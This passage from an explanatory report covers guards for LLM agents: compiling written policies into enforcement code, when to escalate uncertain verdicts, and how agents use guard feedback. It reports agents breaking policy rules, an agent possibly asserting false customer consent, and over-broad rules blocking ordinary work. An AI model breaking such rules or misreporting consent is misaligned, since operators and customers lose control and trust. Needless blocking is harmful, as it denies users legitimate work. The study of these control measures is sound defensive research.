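| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7 | 0.0 | 45.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.7 | 0.0 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.1 |

Asking separate questions failed mainly because it produced false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, flagged every compliant request. Even a much better model, with a 5 percent false alarm rate on each of nine questions, would wrongly flag 37 percent of compliant requests if its errors were independent. The original questions were also about whether a request complied with a ban, and this double negative may have led the smaller models to answer incorrectly.

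The scores are low in any case. About 53 percent of the requests were compliant, so a program that approved everything would have scored higher than every entry in the table except the top left one. The policies were also short and independent of one another. Judging one rule at a time helped the guards in Zhang and colleagues' test mainly because it resolved the exceptions for them, and these policies had no exceptions to resolve.

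### Moving exact conditions into code

Some rules require no judgment once the facts are known. If an airline forbids changes to basic economy tickets, an ordinary program can look up the ticket type and block the change. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)*, a 2025 blog post, argues that access to data should always be controlled this way. The program should decide who may see a file before the language model receives it, because telling the model not to reveal the file doesn't guarantee that it will obey.

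Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a system that turns a written policy into such a program. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list, such as "the ticket is basic economy", and chooses which actions that condition should control. People have already written the code for every condition. Before the agent acts, the program checks the conditions against the company's records and the customer's messages. It ignores the agent's claims, so an agent can't get permission by asserting that the customer agreed.

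Yu and colleagues tested the program on simulated customer service. It cut the share of the agent's changes to airline bookings and accounts that broke the rules from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. In a simulated shop, the share fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. The agent completed at least as many tasks as before, so the program did not reduce violations merely by stopping it from working. The airline result depends partly on a strict reading of the rule about customer confirmation. Under a looser reading, the agent broke the rules 36.8 percent of the time without the program.

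Translating the text into code was much less reliable than the program that enforced it. The language model proposed 79 rules for the airline and 53 for the shop, counting repeated attempts at the same clauses. Structural defects appeared in 37 percent of the airline rules and 13 percent of the shop rules. One clause required the agent to identify customers before doing anything else. The extracted rule blocked every action until the customer had been identified, including the searches that identify customers, so no conversation could have succeeded. A simple automatic check found that the rule blocked the only actions that could satisfy it.

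Another mistake passed the structural checks. A telephone company's policy required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before asking for payment. The extracted rule reversed this, forbidding payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that the agent had completed successfully.

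Other research suggests that meaning is the main difficulty. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, concludes that language models usually produce well-formed formal rules but often get their meaning wrong. None of the studies reported an error rate below 10 percent for meaning on open-ended tasks. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) notes that translating the same policy twice can produce different code. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a program can't recover a condition that the translation left out. The program will then make the same mistake every time, as the Dutch student grant system did with its interpretation of the travel expense rules.

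Even a correct translation can block useful work. In a simulated bank, one rule allowed the agent to pay only accounts that the user had named or paid before. This stopped every attempt to send money to an attacker. But the program also blocked bill payments that the user had requested when the account number appeared only in the bill. The agent completed 79.2 percent of ordinary banking tasks without the program and 70.8 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

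The drop in completed tasks was much larger in a simulated office chat system, where an automatic repair had replaced a narrow rule that never took effect with a broader one. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 attempts to none, but the agent completed only 14.3 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 57.1 percent. Few operators would accept that drop for office messages, though some might for bank transfers.

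A program like this also does not cover harassment or careless medical advice, because Yu and colleagues designed it to control actions, not the wording of replies. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules. The operator therefore still needs a guard for the vague parts of a policy. *ToolGuardian* (2026) suggests that a language model can help interpret a policy as long as the rules remain explicit and people can test them.

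### Passing on uncertain cases

A guard that isn't sure of its verdict can *escalate* the case, which means passing it to a stronger model or a person. This is worth doing if the reviewer is likely enough to correct a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the guard's verdict is wrong, *r* the chance that the reviewer's verdict is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong verdict and *c* the cost of a review. If the guard decides alone, the expected cost is *pL*. If it escalates, the expected cost is *c* + *rL*. Escalation is cheaper when

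p > r + c/L.

Suppose a review costs $1 and the reviewer is wrong 5 percent of the time.

| Cost of a wrong verdict | Escalate if the guard's chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| $2 (a rude comment) | 55% |
| $20 (a wrongly blocked order) | 10% |
| $1,000 (a fraudulent payment) | 5.1% |

The rude comment is never worth escalating, because the operator can reverse any yes-or-no verdict that is more than 50 percent likely to be wrong. For the payment, almost any doubt beyond the reviewer's own error rate justifies escalation.

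The rule works only if the guard tends to be less confident in the verdicts it gets wrong. Suppose it judges 10,000 cases, gets 500 wrong and escalates the 1,000 in which it is least confident. If those include 300 of the mistakes, and review cuts that number to 50, each mistake avoided costs $4. If they include only 60, and review again cuts the number to 50, each mistake avoided costs $100. A guard that relies on shortcuts may be just as confident when it is wrong. For example, if it flags every reply containing the word "refund", nothing in that shortcut would lower its confidence when it flags "I can't promise you a refund."

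If the transcript doesn't contain the answer, even a frontier model reviewing it is as likely to be wrong as the guard. Then *p* equals *r*, and the review doesn't help unless the reviewer also gets more evidence.

Escalation can overload the reviewer too. Patent examiners approved more applications when they had less time, and reviewers of a guard's doubtful cases may likewise accept more of its verdicts as the queue grows. If the reviewers' error rate rises from 5 to 15 percent, the threshold for escalating a possible $20 mistake rises from 10 to 20 percent. The guard should then escalate fewer cases, although a nervous operator might want it to escalate more.

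The operator also has to decide who chooses when to escalate. Zhao and colleagues let agents consult a model that predicted the consequences of their next action. The four agents consulted it at least once in 25 to 47 percent of the office tasks. They changed their plans after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate at which an unsafe action became safe was only 0 to 20 percent. In most of these tests, the adviser was a copy of the agent, so the two probably shared many blind spots. Advice from a different model did not make the one agent tested this way safer either.

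Compulsory checks worked better in the office tasks, where letting a guard block an action until the agent revised it raised safety scores for all four agents by 3 to 10 points out of 100. The agents and guards together used about six times as much text per task as the agents did alone. In the household tasks, however, only one of the four agents completed more tasks safely, and the other three completed slightly or considerably fewer.

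Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the agents used the guard's explanations by replacing them with irrelevant text while keeping the guard's risk judgments. One agent's safety score rose by about 3 points, while its task completion score fell by 10. They then reversed the guard's judgments, so that it blocked what it considered safe and allowed what it considered risky. The agent's completion score fell from 82.4 under the normal guard to 13.7, but its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, so an operator who looked only at safety scores would have chosen the reversed guard.
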